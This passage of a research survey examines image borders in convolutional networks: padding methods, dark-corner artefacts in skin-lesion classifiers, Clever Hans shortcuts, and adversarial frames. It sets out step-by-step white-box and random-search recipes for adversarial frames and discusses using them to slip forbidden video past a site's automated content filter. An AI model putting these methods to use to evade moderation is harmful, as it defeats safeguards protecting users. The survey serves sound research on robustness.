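| VGG16 | 12.41% → 10.54% | 46.93% → 40.66% | 7.02% → 5.49% |
| GoogLeNet | 11.47% → 10.25% | 34.81% → 33.12% | 6.48% → 5.82% |
| ResNet-18 | 12.08% → 8.21% | 36.90% → 31.29% | 5.80% → 5.64% |

These networks were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images. Yang and colleagues then combined random padding with several kinds of augmentation, using VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

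| Augmentation | Error with ordinary padding | Error with random padding | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.41% | 10.54% | 1.87 |
| Rotation | 15.12% | 9.82% | 5.30 |
| Flipping | 10.37% | 8.69% | 1.68 |
| Erasing | 11.03% | 8.89% | 2.14 |
| Flipping and erasing | 8.75% | 7.75% | 1.00 |
| Cropping | 10.54% | 10.08% | 0.46 |
| Cropping and erasing | 8.85% | 8.34% | 0.51 |
| Cropping and flipping | 8.74% | 8.26% | 0.48 |
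| Cropping, flipping and erasing | 7.83% | 7.21% | 0.62 |

Random cropping alone and random padding alone gave the same error, 10.54%. Whenever cropping was used, adding random padding reduced the error by only about half a point. Both methods shift the picture slightly from one training step to the next, which may account for most of the benefit. The larger gains are therefore weak evidence that removing position information helped. Yang and colleagues used ImageNet to prepare the networks for the read-out test but did not report classification accuracy on ImageNet.

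### Partial-convolution padding

Partial convolution, one of the remedies in the previous section, comes from *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018), which describes a network for filling holes in pictures. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Convolution based Padding*, applied it to classifiers by treating the area beyond the border as a hole. The layer first pads with zeros and computes the usual weighted sum, then scales it up to compensate for the missing cells:

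output = (weighted sum) × (cells in the window ÷ real cells in the window) + bias

For a 3×3 filter, this factor is 1 in the image interior, 9/6 = 1.5 at an edge and 9/4 = 2.25 at a corner. In the first section's averaging filter example, these factors raise the values of 6/9 and 4/9 to 1, so the dark rim disappears.

With the same scaling, an edge detector still responds to the border. The filter with columns −1, 0 and 1 outputs 3 at the left border of a uniform image, and partial convolution raises this to 4.5. A network could therefore still learn to detect the border. Alsallakh and colleagues found more symmetric filters in networks with partial convolution, which shows that training with it changes the weights, but neither group counted padding-aware filters.

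Liu and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet, five times for each padding mode, and report the mean accuracy.

| Network | Zero | Reflect | Partial convolution | Gain over zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.68% | 73.46% | 74.00% | 0.32 |
| VGG19 | 74.44% | 74.00% | 75.13% | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 76.17% | 76.61% | 0.48 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.83% | 77.85% | 78.19% | 0.36 |
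| ResNet-152 | 78.18% | 77.81% | 78.43% | 0.25 |

The gains are small but better supported than most in this area, because every network improved and repeated runs usually varied by less than the gain. Computing time increased by about 3–4% once the network had stored the scaling factors. In the same table, reflect padding, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend, made almost no difference on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the other three networks.

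Liu and colleagues also switched the padding after training. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with zero padding fell from 76.1% to 59.8% when they ran it with partial convolution. Switching from partial convolution to zero padding lowered accuracy only from 76.6% to 75.9%. Weights trained with zero padding therefore depend heavily on how the network handles the border. By contrast, only 67 labels changed when Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues altered 81 filters. This suggests that the dependence is spread across many filters, not confined to those that pass their test. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable because they replaced zero padding with different methods.

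In a segmentation test on street scenes, partial convolution helped more near the image border than elsewhere. Its overlap score was 0.38 points higher than zero padding's over the whole image and 1.25 points higher over the outer 23% of the area.

### Learned padding

Alrasheedi, Zhong and Huang (2023), in *Padding Module*, train a small predictor to continue the picture beyond its border. The outermost row of a feature map is known, so the module can practise by predicting it from the row just inside. It then uses the same rule to predict the first row outside the map:

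1. Take the outermost row or column on each of the four sides as the targets, and their inner neighbours as the inputs.
2. Slide a filter of three weights along each input to predict the corresponding target. Each channel has its own filter, which it uses on all four sides.
3. Adjust the filter to reduce the squared error of these predictions.
4. Apply the filter to the outermost rows and columns to create one line of padding on every side, averaging the two predictions at each corner.
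5. For thicker padding, repeat step 4 from the new border.

The filter learns only to extend the feature map smoothly, whether or not this helps classification, because the classifier's own loss does not train the module.

On CIFAR-10, learned padding before every convolution raised VGG16's accuracy from 91.43% with zero padding to 92.92%, a gain of 1.49 points. It raised the accuracy of ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, from 94.64% to 95.08%. The paper's abstract gives the VGG16 gain over zero padding as 1.23 points, but that is the margin over a third method, which fills the border with local averages. Training with learned padding took about twice as long. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between repeated runs, so the 0.44-point gain on ResNet50V2 in particular could be partly chance. Alrasheedi and colleagues did not measure position information either.

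### Rows and columns of zeros inside training images

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also expect that an attacker could trigger padding-aware filters by inserting a single row or column of zeros anywhere in an image, with unpredictable effects on the output. As a defence, they suggest inserting such lines at random positions in training images, so that a line of zeros no longer reliably marks the border. They strongly recommend this for critical applications, but tested neither the attack nor the defence.

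The attack may be harder than they suggest. Each layer adds its own padding, and the first layer of all three networks contained no padding-aware filters. That layer usually changes a line of zeros in the image before it reaches any filter that detects padding. The defence has a matching weakness, because zeros in the input image do not produce equivalent lines in the deeper feature maps. Inserting lines of zeros directly into those maps would be closer to what these filters detect.

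### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have continued to measure accuracy and sensitivity to position. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* uses a method similar to learned padding, predicting values beyond the border from those inside. In a trained image-enlarging network, zero padding was up to 40 times worse than replicate padding or the best predictor at approximating the real feature maps. But the choice of padding made no difference to networks whose training ignored the outer five pixels of the output.

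Errors at the border mattered more in *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025). With zero or replicate padding, they created false bubbles of hot material that rose and destabilised the simulation. The researchers solved this by training separate filters for the interior, edges and corners. This gives the network the exact location of the border, which random padding is meant to hide.

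*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) keeps the padding in VGG16 but changes how the network combines its final features. Averaging them over all positions made accuracy on handwritten digits almost independent of where the digit was. The experiments on global pooling showed that such averages can still contain position information, so the network may still have this information but no longer use it for this task. The paper tested the network on shifted digits but not against adversarial attacks.

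Gavrikov and Keuper compared padding modes under adversarial attack. In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose padding images at test time to detect and counter attacks on vision-language models, which link pictures to text.

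## Dark corners in skin-lesion images and other natural border marks

Many photographs have border artefacts, which are marks at the edge that are not part of the scene, such as a black bar, a caption or the dark rim of a lens. They can change a classifier's output without an attacker, even in a product that doctors use to assess skin lesions.

Doctors photograph skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light. The lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the corners can come out black. The size of these dark corners depends on the zoom, the device's settings and any later cropping. With a large lesion, the doctor may be unable to zoom in far enough to avoid them.

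### A market-approved network for skin cancer

Moleanalyzer-Pro, made by FotoFinder Systems, is a convolutional network with European approval as a medical device. It gives each lesion a malignancy score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as malignant. In 2021, researchers tested it on images of 233 lesions, 60 malignant and 173 benign. None of the images had dark corners. The researchers then made three copies of each image, adding small, medium and large dark corners. According to Pewton and Yap's *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset* (2022), these covered 7%, 25% and 50% of the image. All four sets showed the same lesions, so any difference in the scores must come from the alteration.

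Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions the network flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions it does not flag. Small and medium corners left both at about their original levels, but large corners did not. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Images | Malignant lesions flagged | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No dark corners | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 167 of 173 (96.5%) |
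| Large dark corners | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 152 of 173 (87.9%) |

The loss of specificity was statistically significant, but the gain in sensitivity was not. For a patient with a harmless mole, the risk of a false alarm rose from 3.5% to 12.1%. A false alarm can lead to weeks of worry and unnecessary removal of the mole.

The effect is larger where cancer is rarer than in this test. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, 20 of them malignant. At the rates above, the network would raise about 34 false alarms without dark corners and 119 with large ones, while finding 18 or 19 of the cancers. The share of flagged lesions that are malignant would drop from about 35% to 14%.

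The network could still tell malignant from benign lesions about as well as before. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.961 without dark corners and 0.962 with large ones. The corners therefore raised the scores without making the ranking worse, which pushed too many benign lesions above the fixed cut-off of 0.5. A higher cut-off for such images might restore much of the specificity. The stable AUC also suggests that the corners hid little diagnostic information, even when they covered half the image.

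Pewton and Yap point out that the test was small and used only one network. Most of the patients were fair-skinned people living in Germany, and the group had an increased risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

### Dark corners as a cue for melanoma

A border artefact could raise the scores in two ways. The network may have learned to associate the artefact with a particular diagnosis because the two often occurred together in its training images. Or the artefact may be unfamiliar, so that training never corrected the network's response to it. A learned association should push the answer towards that diagnosis. The effect of an unfamiliar artefact is harder to predict, but it should shrink if the network trains on images with the artefact from every class.

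The first explanation is plausible for dark corners because they are much more common in published images of melanoma than in those of other lesions. Pewton and Yap inspected 9,810 images, half of melanomas and half of other lesions, from the ISIC collections, the main public source of skin-lesion images.

| Border artefact | Melanoma images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 2,062 | 569 |
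| Black bars | 66 | 270 |
| Background visible beyond the skin | 10 | 3 |

Dark corners appear in 42% of the melanoma images and 12% of the others. Classifying images with dark corners as melanoma and all others as harmless would be right about 65% of the time without using the lesion itself, compared with 50% for guessing. By contrast, four-fifths of the black bars are in images of other lesions.

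Pewton and Yap developed software to remove the dark corners. It finds the bright circle in the image, crops as much of the surrounding black as it can and enlarges the rest. It then fills the remaining corners by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from those nearby. They used two inpainting methods: Navier–Stokes, which continues lines of equal brightness into the gap, and Telea, which works inwards from the gap's edge using weighted averages.

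To check the inpainting, they put artificial dark corners on clean images from another collection and compared the repaired versions with the originals. For large corners, inpainting raised the similarity to the original from 0.35 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. Inpainting produces plausible skin, but it cannot recover the part of a lesion that the corner hid.

Removing the corners had a mixed effect on accuracy. Pewton and Yap tested 18 networks and give these figures for the best three.

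| Network | Original images | Telea | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionResNetV2 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| DenseNet121 | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 75% | 79% | 77% |

These figures cannot show whether the networks relied on the corners. Dark corners were associated with melanoma in both the training and validation images, so a network that used them would have scored well on this dataset. Removing them could lower its accuracy here but make it more reliable in a clinic where dark corners are not associated with melanoma.

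Pewton and Yap provide more direct evidence. They added dark corners to an image of a harmless lesion that InceptionResNetV2 had classified correctly. The network was still correct with small corners, but with medium or large ones it classified the lesion as melanoma. We would expect this if the network had learned to treat dark corners as a sign of melanoma, although they show only one such image.

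### The photographer's tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs widely used to compare image classifiers, contains a clearer case of a learned cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found that about a fifth of the set's horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

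They compared two classifiers with excellent test accuracy on horses and other categories. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image as a list of numbers and is not a neural network. To see what each relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation:

1. Take the classifier's score for "horse".
2. Divide it among the values that directly produced it, in proportion to their contributions.
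3. Divide each share in the same way at the layer before, and continue back to the pixels.

The pixel values add up to the original score and can be displayed as a heatmap. The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's score hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Both effects are as expected if that classifier had learned the tag as a cue for "horse". The neural network's stable score shows that not every classifier trained on tagged pictures relies on the tag.

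Ordinary testing could not reveal the problem because the tag was part of the benchmark. The preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), notes that the problem had gone undetected for almost a decade. To search more systematically, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity. For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups of horse pictures. The classifier relied on the tag in two of them, one containing upright pictures and the other wide ones. In the other two groups, it relied on a horse and rider or on hurdles and other riding equipment.

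Nauta and colleagues (2022, described in Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) deliberately created a learned cue by training a skin cancer classifier on images in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they inserted patches into images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses increased significantly. The cause is certain because the researchers controlled which class had the patches.

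### A network trained without dark corners

Pewton and colleagues tested the second explanation, unfamiliar input, in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (2024). They trained an InceptionResNetV2 network on images without dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. They then tested it on 4,124 images that all had dark corners. Melanomas made up half of each set.

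The network nevertheless classified almost every image with large dark corners as melanoma. Its specificity on these images was 1%, so it correctly classified only about four of 423 harmless lesions as harmless. Pewton and colleagues relate this to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas. The network may have learned that dark areas suggest melanoma, which is reasonable for skin, and applied this to the corners as well.

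Dark corners did not cause all of the network's errors, however. Its accuracy was 82% on corner-free validation images but 58% on test images whose dark corners covered less than 1% of the area. Specificity on those test images was 26%, about the same as on images with medium corners (24%). The validation and test sets must also have differed in some other way, possibly in their make-up, since the researchers had to add images from outside the original dataset to balance the classes.

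A fairer comparison uses the same test images before and after filling the dark corners. Filling made almost no difference when the corners were small, but it raised specificity from 1% to as much as 50% when they were large. Pewton and colleagues also trained two more networks, one on images with sharp-edged artificial corners and the other on images whose artificial corners had blurred edges, like real ones. The table gives the results for large corners.

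| Corners in training images | Corners in test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| None | Filled, Navier–Stokes | 81% | 43% | 0.67 |
| None | Filled, Telea | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Sharp-edged | Unchanged | 96% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Blurred | Unchanged | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Sharp-edged | Filled, Telea | 65% | 62% | 0.71 |

Training with blurred corners stopped the network from classifying everything as melanoma, but it then missed 61% of the melanomas. For a patient, a missed melanoma is usually far worse than a false alarm. Pewton and colleagues recommend further work on artificial corners rather than filling, partly because filling takes a lot of computation. For large corners, however, filling gave a higher AUC in their tests, and combining the two gave the best result.

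They also examined heatmaps, which for the corner-free network were strongest in the dark area outside the lens. Increasing the contrast of some test images revealed faint patterns there, probably from light leaking out of the dermatoscope. They suggest that the network may have learned spurious correlations involving these patterns, but its training images had no dark corners from which to learn them.

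Heatmaps are a poor guide to accuracy. In images with large dark corners, the heatmaps of the network trained on sharp-edged corners were strongly concentrated on the lesion, yet its specificity on those images was only 13%. This weakens the argument in Pewton and Yap's earlier paper that filling the corners helped because it shifted the heatmaps towards the lesion.

The results from the corner-free network show that dark corners can cause false alarms without being a learned cue. Either a learned cue or unfamiliar input could explain Moleanalyzer-Pro's results in the 2021 test. Moleanalyzer-Pro did not react to small corners, which slightly favours unfamiliar input. In the ISIC images that Pewton and Yap counted, 75% of those with small corners showed melanomas, compared with 80% of those with large ones, so a network that had learned to treat the presence of corners as a sign of melanoma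 should have reacted to small ones too. This argument holds only if Moleanalyzer-Pro's training images resembled the ISIC collection.

### Black bars and other padding added by preprocessing

Preprocessing software also creates border artefacts when it adds bars to make an oblong photograph square. The bars are at the top and bottom of a wide picture and at the sides of a tall one. They cover 25% of the square for a 4:3 photograph and 44% for a 16:9 photograph.

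The bars therefore preserve information about the shape of the original photograph, which can indicate the camera or clinic it came from. If one clinic supplies most of the cancer images and uses a different format from the others, the bars become a cue for cancer. If every training image has the same bars, they carry no information about the diagnosis, but changing the preprocessing later would make new inputs differ from the training images. In the ISIC images, black bars were about four times as common among other lesions as among melanomas, so a network trained on these images could learn to associate bars with harmless lesions. Pewton and Yap did not test this separately.

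Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the same neural network that had not used the tag on horse pictures did use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network took only square inputs, so preprocessing padded the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly a uniform blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed the network's use of padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and discovered it only by grouping the heatmaps automatically.

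*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reviews such shortcuts, including watermarks in image classification and hospital identifiers and scanner properties in medical imaging. To find them before training, researchers need to know which images carry which marks. *DermArtifactDB* labels dermatoscope images from public collections for seven kinds of artefact. A set of specialised detectors and a separate neural network produced the labels, which experts then reviewed. With these labels, researchers can count how often each mark occurs with each diagnosis, as Pewton and Yap did by hand.

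## An adversarial frame around an unchanged picture

Dark corners, source tags and black bars change a classifier's answers by accident, but someone who chooses a border's pixels deliberately can do much more damage. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Zając, Żołna and colleagues (2018) cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76% to 11% by putting a border one pixel wide around photographs, without changing the photographs themselves. Their border is an adversarial frame, a thin, visible strip whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a classifier err. The attack is universal, meaning that the same frame works on different images, and attaching it to a new image takes almost no computation.

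### Training one frame for all images

The method needs white-box access because it uses the classifier's gradients. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the frame changes:

1. Fill the frame with random values.
2. Take a batch of 32 labelled training images and surround each one with the current frame.
3. Run the framed images through the classifier and measure the average loss.
4. Compute how each frame pixel affects this loss, and adjust the frame to raise it.
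5. Repeat with new batches until the frame stops improving.

If θ is the frame and f_y the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, the attacker's aim is to

minimise the average of log f_y(x surrounded by θ) over all training images x

The frame becomes universal because each batch contains different pictures, so an adjustment helps in the long run only if it misleads the classifier on many of them.

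Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, but step 4 could push them outside this range. Zając and colleagues therefore store an unrestricted number z for each colour value and pass it through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result always stays within the range: it is 0.5 for z = 0, about 0.95 for z = 3 and about 0.05 for z = −3.

The number of pixels in a frame of width W around an image of height h and width w is

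(h + 2W)(w + 2W) − hw = 2W(h + w + 2W)

A frame of width W = 1 around a 224×224 image has 900 pixels, or 2,700 colour values. Frames of width 2, 3 and 4 have 1,808, 2,724 and 3,648 pixels. The widest of these makes up less than 7% of the framed image.

### Results on photographs and videos

The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classified 76.13% of unframed photographs correctly. Zając and colleagues trained the frames on ImageNet's training images and measured accuracy on the full validation set. For comparison, they tried two untrained frames, one black and one of random noise.

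| Frame | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Random noise | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Adversarial | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The four-pixel frame reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would get the same score, because ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of images from each of 1,000 classes.

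At a width of one pixel, the black frame lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, the noise frame by 6.0 and the adversarial frame by 65.6. Most of the adversarial frame's effect therefore comes from its pixel values, not from the presence of a border. The smaller drops from the black and noise frames may be partly due to the larger image size. A framed photograph is 226 to 232 pixels wide, which gives ResNet-50 a final feature map of 8×8 instead of the usual 7×7, and the paper has no control with unframed photographs of that size.

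The attack is strong even though pixels at the edge have fewer paths to the output than central ones. A frame pixel can take any colour, whereas faint perturbations are usually limited to 8/255 per value, and the training adjusts all the frame's pixels together. The experiments do not show that the border is especially vulnerable, because they do not compare it with a strip of equal area elsewhere in the picture. Zając and colleagues also did not vary the network's padding, so padding's role in the attack is unknown.

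They repeated the test on UCF101, a collection of videos that each show a person performing one of 101 actions. The classifier was a version of ResNeXt-101 whose filters extend through time as well as space. It takes clips of 16 consecutive stills, which were 112×112 pixels before framing. Every still had the same frame. Accuracy without a frame was 85.95%.

| Frame | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
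|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |
| Random noise | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| Adversarial | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

Thin frames were much less effective here. A one-pixel frame takes up about 3.5% of a framed still, the same share as a two-pixel frame around a photograph, but it left accuracy at 65.77%, while the frame around the photographs left it at 0.44%. A frame's area is therefore a poor predictor of its strength across different networks and tasks.

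In work on video, "adversarial frames" can also mean extra stills added to a clip, rather than borders around the picture. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) add a few stills, such as a "thanks for watching" screen, and perturb only those.

### Why so many pictures become maypoles

The training objective rewards any wrong answer, but the resulting frame usually makes ResNet-50 predict one class, "maypole". With a three-pixel frame, the classifier gave this label to a Boston terrier, an elephant, a petrol pump and a cat. When the researchers retrained the frame from scratch, it usually led to the same class.

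One class unsurprisingly dominates, because a frame that makes the classifier label every picture a maypole causes errors on 999 of the 1,000 classes with a single pattern. Zając and colleagues suggest that the maypole class dominates because maypoles are colourful and so easy for a strip of bright pixels to imitate, but they did not test this explanation.

To check whether the attack depends on such a convenient class, they chose eight target classes at random and trained a four-pixel frame for each. On average, ResNet-50 assigned 99.66% of the framed ImageNet pictures to the target class. The rate ranged from 99.15% to 99.98% across the eight targets, so the attack can work almost equally well for many classes.

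The researchers also produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. The heatmaps highlighted the object in unframed photographs and the borders in framed ones. This fits the idea that the frame supplies the evidence for the wrong class. However, the paper shows only a few examples, and Grad-CAM usually works on a network's last feature maps. These maps, at 8×8 positions, are too coarse to separate a frame a few pixels wide from the part of the photograph beside it.

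### What resizing does to the frame

Adding a frame makes an image larger. Most modern convolutional networks can process the larger image, but a classifier with a fixed input size cannot. Zając and colleagues therefore compared four ways of attaching the frame to a 224×224 photograph.

| Method | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the frame and keep the larger size | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
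| Add the frame, then shrink the whole image to 224×224 | 56.12% | 20.00% | 5.32% | 1.19% |
| Shrink the photograph, then add the frame to reach 224×224 | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Replace the photograph's outermost pixels with the frame | 43.78% | 3.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |

Shrinking the image after framing weakens the attack most, because it mixes each frame pixel with its neighbours, so the classifier receives different values from those the attacker optimised. The effect is particularly strong for a one-pixel frame, since all its pixels lie next to the photograph. In a wider frame, many pixels mix only with other frame pixels, so more of the pattern remains.

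An attacker who expected this shrinking could probably do better. The second and fourth methods reused the frames trained for the first and third, respectively, so the frames were not trained to withstand shrinking. If the attacker also shrank the framed images during training, the frame could adapt to the mixing. The accuracies in these two rows are therefore not a reliable measure of how much protection resizing offers.

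The gap between the first and third methods has a different cause, because in both cases the researchers trained the frame for the way they used it. The frames also have nearly the same number of pixels (900 and 892 at a width of one). Uneven padding may be responsible, though the paper does not test this. On a 224-pixel-wide image, the rightmost final output of a ResNet is centred 31 pixels from the right edge, as the traffic-light section showed. On a 226-pixel-wide image, by the same calculation, it is centred one pixel from that edge, so the right and bottom sides of the frame may have more influence.

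### Frames compared with patches

An adversarial patch is a small, visible area of optimised pixels that replaces part of a picture. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues trained patches at random positions, sizes and angles so that they would also work as printed stickers. One sticker, placed on a table beside a banana, made VGG16 classify the scene as a toaster. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg used smaller patches that do not cover the main object. Patch attacks remain a concern. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a defence against them, describes LaVAN as a stronger real-world threat than the earlier patches.

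Zając and colleagues compared their frames with the published results for both.

| Attack | Share of image | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, width 1 | 1.8% | Around the image | 10.53% of answers still correct |
| Frame, width 4 | 6.8% | Around the image | 99.66% of images assigned to the target class |
| LaVAN patch | 2.0% | Bottom right corner | 74.1% assigned to the target class, 78.9% misclassified |
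| Brown and colleagues' patch | About 10% | Random | About 90% assigned to the target class |

They conclude that frames seem to do more damage per altered pixel, but acknowledge that the attacks differ in shape, position and design. These differences are large enough to make the comparison only suggestive.

A universal patch is harder to make effective than a frame because it has to be trained to work in many positions. Karmon and colleagues made a patch for one image and one location, and moving it by a single pixel restored the classifier's original answer. A frame is always in the same place, so its effect can depend on exact alignment.

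The measures of success also differ. Karmon and colleagues trained each patch towards a target class, and their 78.9% includes every resulting error. The one-pixel frame was trained for the easier task of causing any error, and Zając and colleagues give no targeted results for that width. The LaVAN test used Inception v3 and 100 images, while the frame test used ResNet-50 and the full validation set.

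How the frame is attached matters even more. The 10.53% comes from a frame that enlarges the image, whereas a patch replaces pixels. When the image size was fixed at 224×224, a one-pixel frame left 33.87% or 43.78% of the answers correct, depending on the method. The LaVAN patch left only about 21% of the classifier's original answers unchanged, so it appears to have been stronger than the frame at that fixed size.

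### Building a frame without the model's weights

A black-box attacker can't compute the model's gradients, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) use random search in *Sparse-RS*. They try a random change, query the model and keep the change only if it helps. Their attacks use the model's score for every class, not just the predicted class. Unlike Zając and colleagues, they replace the outermost pixels of a 224×224 image and, in their main tests, make a new frame for each picture.

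Square Attack, an earlier random-search method, recolours one square at a time. It starts with large squares, which quickly find a roughly suitable pattern, and refines the result with smaller ones. This suits a square patch but not a frame, which is too narrow for the large squares. In a frame two pixels wide, the largest square that fits covers 2×2 pixels, or four of the frame's 1,776. (The paper gives the total as 1,176, apparently a misprint.)

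The version for frames, Frame-RS, allows the square to extend beyond the frame:

1. Set every colour value in the frame to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Choose a random frame pixel as one corner of a square.
3. Give all frame pixels inside the square the same random colour, with red, green and blue each fully on or off. Leave the rest of the picture unchanged.
4. Query the model. Keep the new colours if they reduce the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, and otherwise undo the change.
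5. Repeat with smaller squares, then with single pixels, and finally with one colour channel of a pixel at a time.

A 12×12 square can recolour 24 pixels along one side of a two-pixel frame, or an L-shaped group of 44 at a corner. In a targeted attack, step 4 keeps changes that make the target class more likely.

Croce and colleagues tested frames and patches on 500 ImageNet images, using a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. The table gives the success rate, with the median number of queries in brackets. The median includes unsuccessful attempts.

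| Attack | Pixels changed | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted frame, squares inside the frame | 1,776 | 77.8% (1,292) | 80.7% (1,039) |
| Untargeted frame, Frame-RS | 1,776 | 90.2% (763) | 94.0% (588) |
| Untargeted patch | 400 | 87.8% (429) | 79.5% (438) |
| Targeted frame, squares inside the frame | 2,652 | 32.9% (50,000) | 47.5% (48,439) |
| Targeted frame, Frame-RS | 2,652 | 65.7% (27,590) | 88.0% (15,325) |
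| Targeted patch | 1,600 | 72.7% (14,407) | 55.6% (34,775) |

Allowing the squares to overlap the edge of the frame clearly helped, although Frame-RS also differs in its starting pattern and its single-channel changes. In the untargeted tests, the mean number of queries is higher than the median because a minority of images need far more queries. For Frame-RS, the mean was 2,366 on VGG-16 and 1,992 on ResNet-50. In the targeted tests, a median of 50,000 means that at least half of the attacks used the whole budget. A white-box attack, which uses gradients, succeeded on every image in all four frame settings, so when Frame-RS failed, suitable frames existed but were hard to find.

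Frames also showed no general advantage per pixel over patches in these tests, which used the same networks for both attacks. On VGG-16, the targeted patch succeeded more often than the frame, even though the patch had only 60% as many pixels. On ResNet-50, the frame was far more successful, but it also had more pixels. The patch had the further advantage that it could be placed in the best position for each picture, including on top of the object.

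Croce and colleagues also used random search to build universal, targeted frames six pixels wide. Each frame took 100,000 steps with 30 images per step, or about three million evaluations of the model. On 5,000 new images, the frames succeeded 55.5% of the time with VGG-16 and 65.3% with ResNet-50, averaged over ten target classes. Unlike the white-box frames, which had nearly uniform success across eight targets, these varied widely by target. The rates were 96.5% and 99.8% for "digital clock", but 2.5% and 4.1% for the colobus, a monkey.

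### Evading a content filter

In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Zając, Żołna and colleagues motivate the attack with a scenario in which someone wants to get a forbidden video past a sharing site's automatic filter without spoiling it for viewers. The two-page conference version (2019) gives violence and pornography as examples. A frame seems well suited to this purpose because it hides none of the content, does not flicker, and needs no new computation for each video.

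The experiments support only part of this scenario. They show that one frame can mislead a known video classifier on many clips the frame was not trained on. But that classifier recognises human actions, and the attack counts any wrong action as a success, whereas someone evading a filter needs the specific answer "allowed". The targeted results on ImageNet suggest that a frame could be trained for this, but neither version of the paper tests a moderation system.

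The uploader would not normally have the filter's weights either. Zając and colleagues defend their white-box setting by citing earlier work in which attackers trained an attack on a substitute model and then used it successfully on the real one, but they did not test whether frames transfer this way. Croce and colleagues did, using universal, targeted frames six pixels wide. Frames made for VGG-16 succeeded on 99.4% of new images with that network and 0.0% with ResNet-50. Frames made for ResNet-50 succeeded on 99.8% with that network and 0.0% with VGG-16. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the scenario. However, making an unfamiliar network predict one chosen class out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any error, and a filter with only two possible outputs might be easier to mislead.

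The site's own processing is another obstacle. Zając and colleagues added the frame after reducing the video to 112×112 pixels, but an uploader has to add it before the site resizes the video. If the site shrinks a video from 1,120 pixels wide to 112, a border must start 40 pixels wide to end up four pixels wide. It must also survive the mixing of neighbouring pixels during resizing and any video compression, which the paper did not test. A site that classifies only the centre of each video image would remove the frame altogether.

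Random search against the filter itself would not require a substitute model, but the uploader would need to see how each small change affects the filter's scores. A site that only accepts or rejects an upload does not provide those scores, and the uploader would have to submit hundreds or thousands of versions of the forbidden video to find a frame that works.

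## Faint changes confined to the edge pixels

An edge-confined perturbation alters the picture itself, unlike a visible frame, but it is harder to notice because the attacker changes only the pixels near the edge, and only slightly. Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, tested this approach on six convolutional networks and a vision transformer (described below). They call it a boundary attack, a name also used for an unrelated method that follows a classifier's decision boundary.

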